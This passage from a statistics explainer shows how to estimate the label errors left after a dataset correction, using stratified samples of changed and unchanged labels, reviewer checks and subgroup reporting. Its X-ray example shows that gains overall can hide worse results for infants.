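Estimating how many errors remain requires both samples. Among the changed labels, 50 of 200 are now wrong, or 25%. Among the unchanged ones, it is 8 of 400, or 2%. Weighting these by the sizes of the two groups gives a label error rate of

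$$0.06 \times 25\% + 0.94 \times 2\% = 3.4\%$$

compared with 7.0% before the correction. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{0.06^2 \times \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{200} + 0.94^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{400}} \approx 0.7\%$$

which gives an interval of 2.0% to 4.7%. With only eight errors in the larger group, this formula is a little crude, and one better suited to small counts gives 2.4% to 5.2%.

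Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the unchanged labels, so reviewing more of them would help most. Checking only the changed labels would show that the correction helped but would miss about 190 of the roughly 340 remaining errors.

The reviewers make mistakes too. If they were wrong about 2% of the time, they would report about eight errors among 400 correct labels. A second and third person should therefore check every label on which the reviewer and the dataset disagree. Penquitt and colleagues warn that careless checking may introduce more errors than it fixes. In their study, getting 11 answers to one simple question took 38 seconds per box, while the full procedure took 125 seconds.

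### Reporting errors and accuracy by subgroup

Someone who wants both truer labels and a better classifier should report both the remaining label errors and test accuracy, as Nguyen and colleagues do. The two measures sometimes change together. On news articles labeled by a language model, one correction method raised the label error rate from 19.0% to 29.9%, and the classifier's F1 score fell from 78.6 to 61.7. But on aerial photographs, another method lowered the error rate from 11.6% to 9.9% while F1 stayed at 90.5, so F1 alone would not have shown that the labels improved.

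Both figures are also needed for each subgroup. The following table adds label error rates to the earlier example of 10,000 X-rays, including 200 of infants. In that example, a correction fixes some adult labels but relabels some infant X-rays by the adult rule. Infants also make up 2% of the test set.

| | Label error rate, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.0% → 0.6% | 91.0% → 91.5% |
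| Infants | 40% → 45% | 60% → 50% |
| All | 1.8% → 1.5% | 90.4% → 90.7% |

Both figures improve overall but get worse for infants. A random audit of 400 X-rays would include only about eight from infants, far too few to reveal the problem. Re-labelling all 200 infant X-rays would take half as much work as that audit and would measure their label error rate without sampling error.
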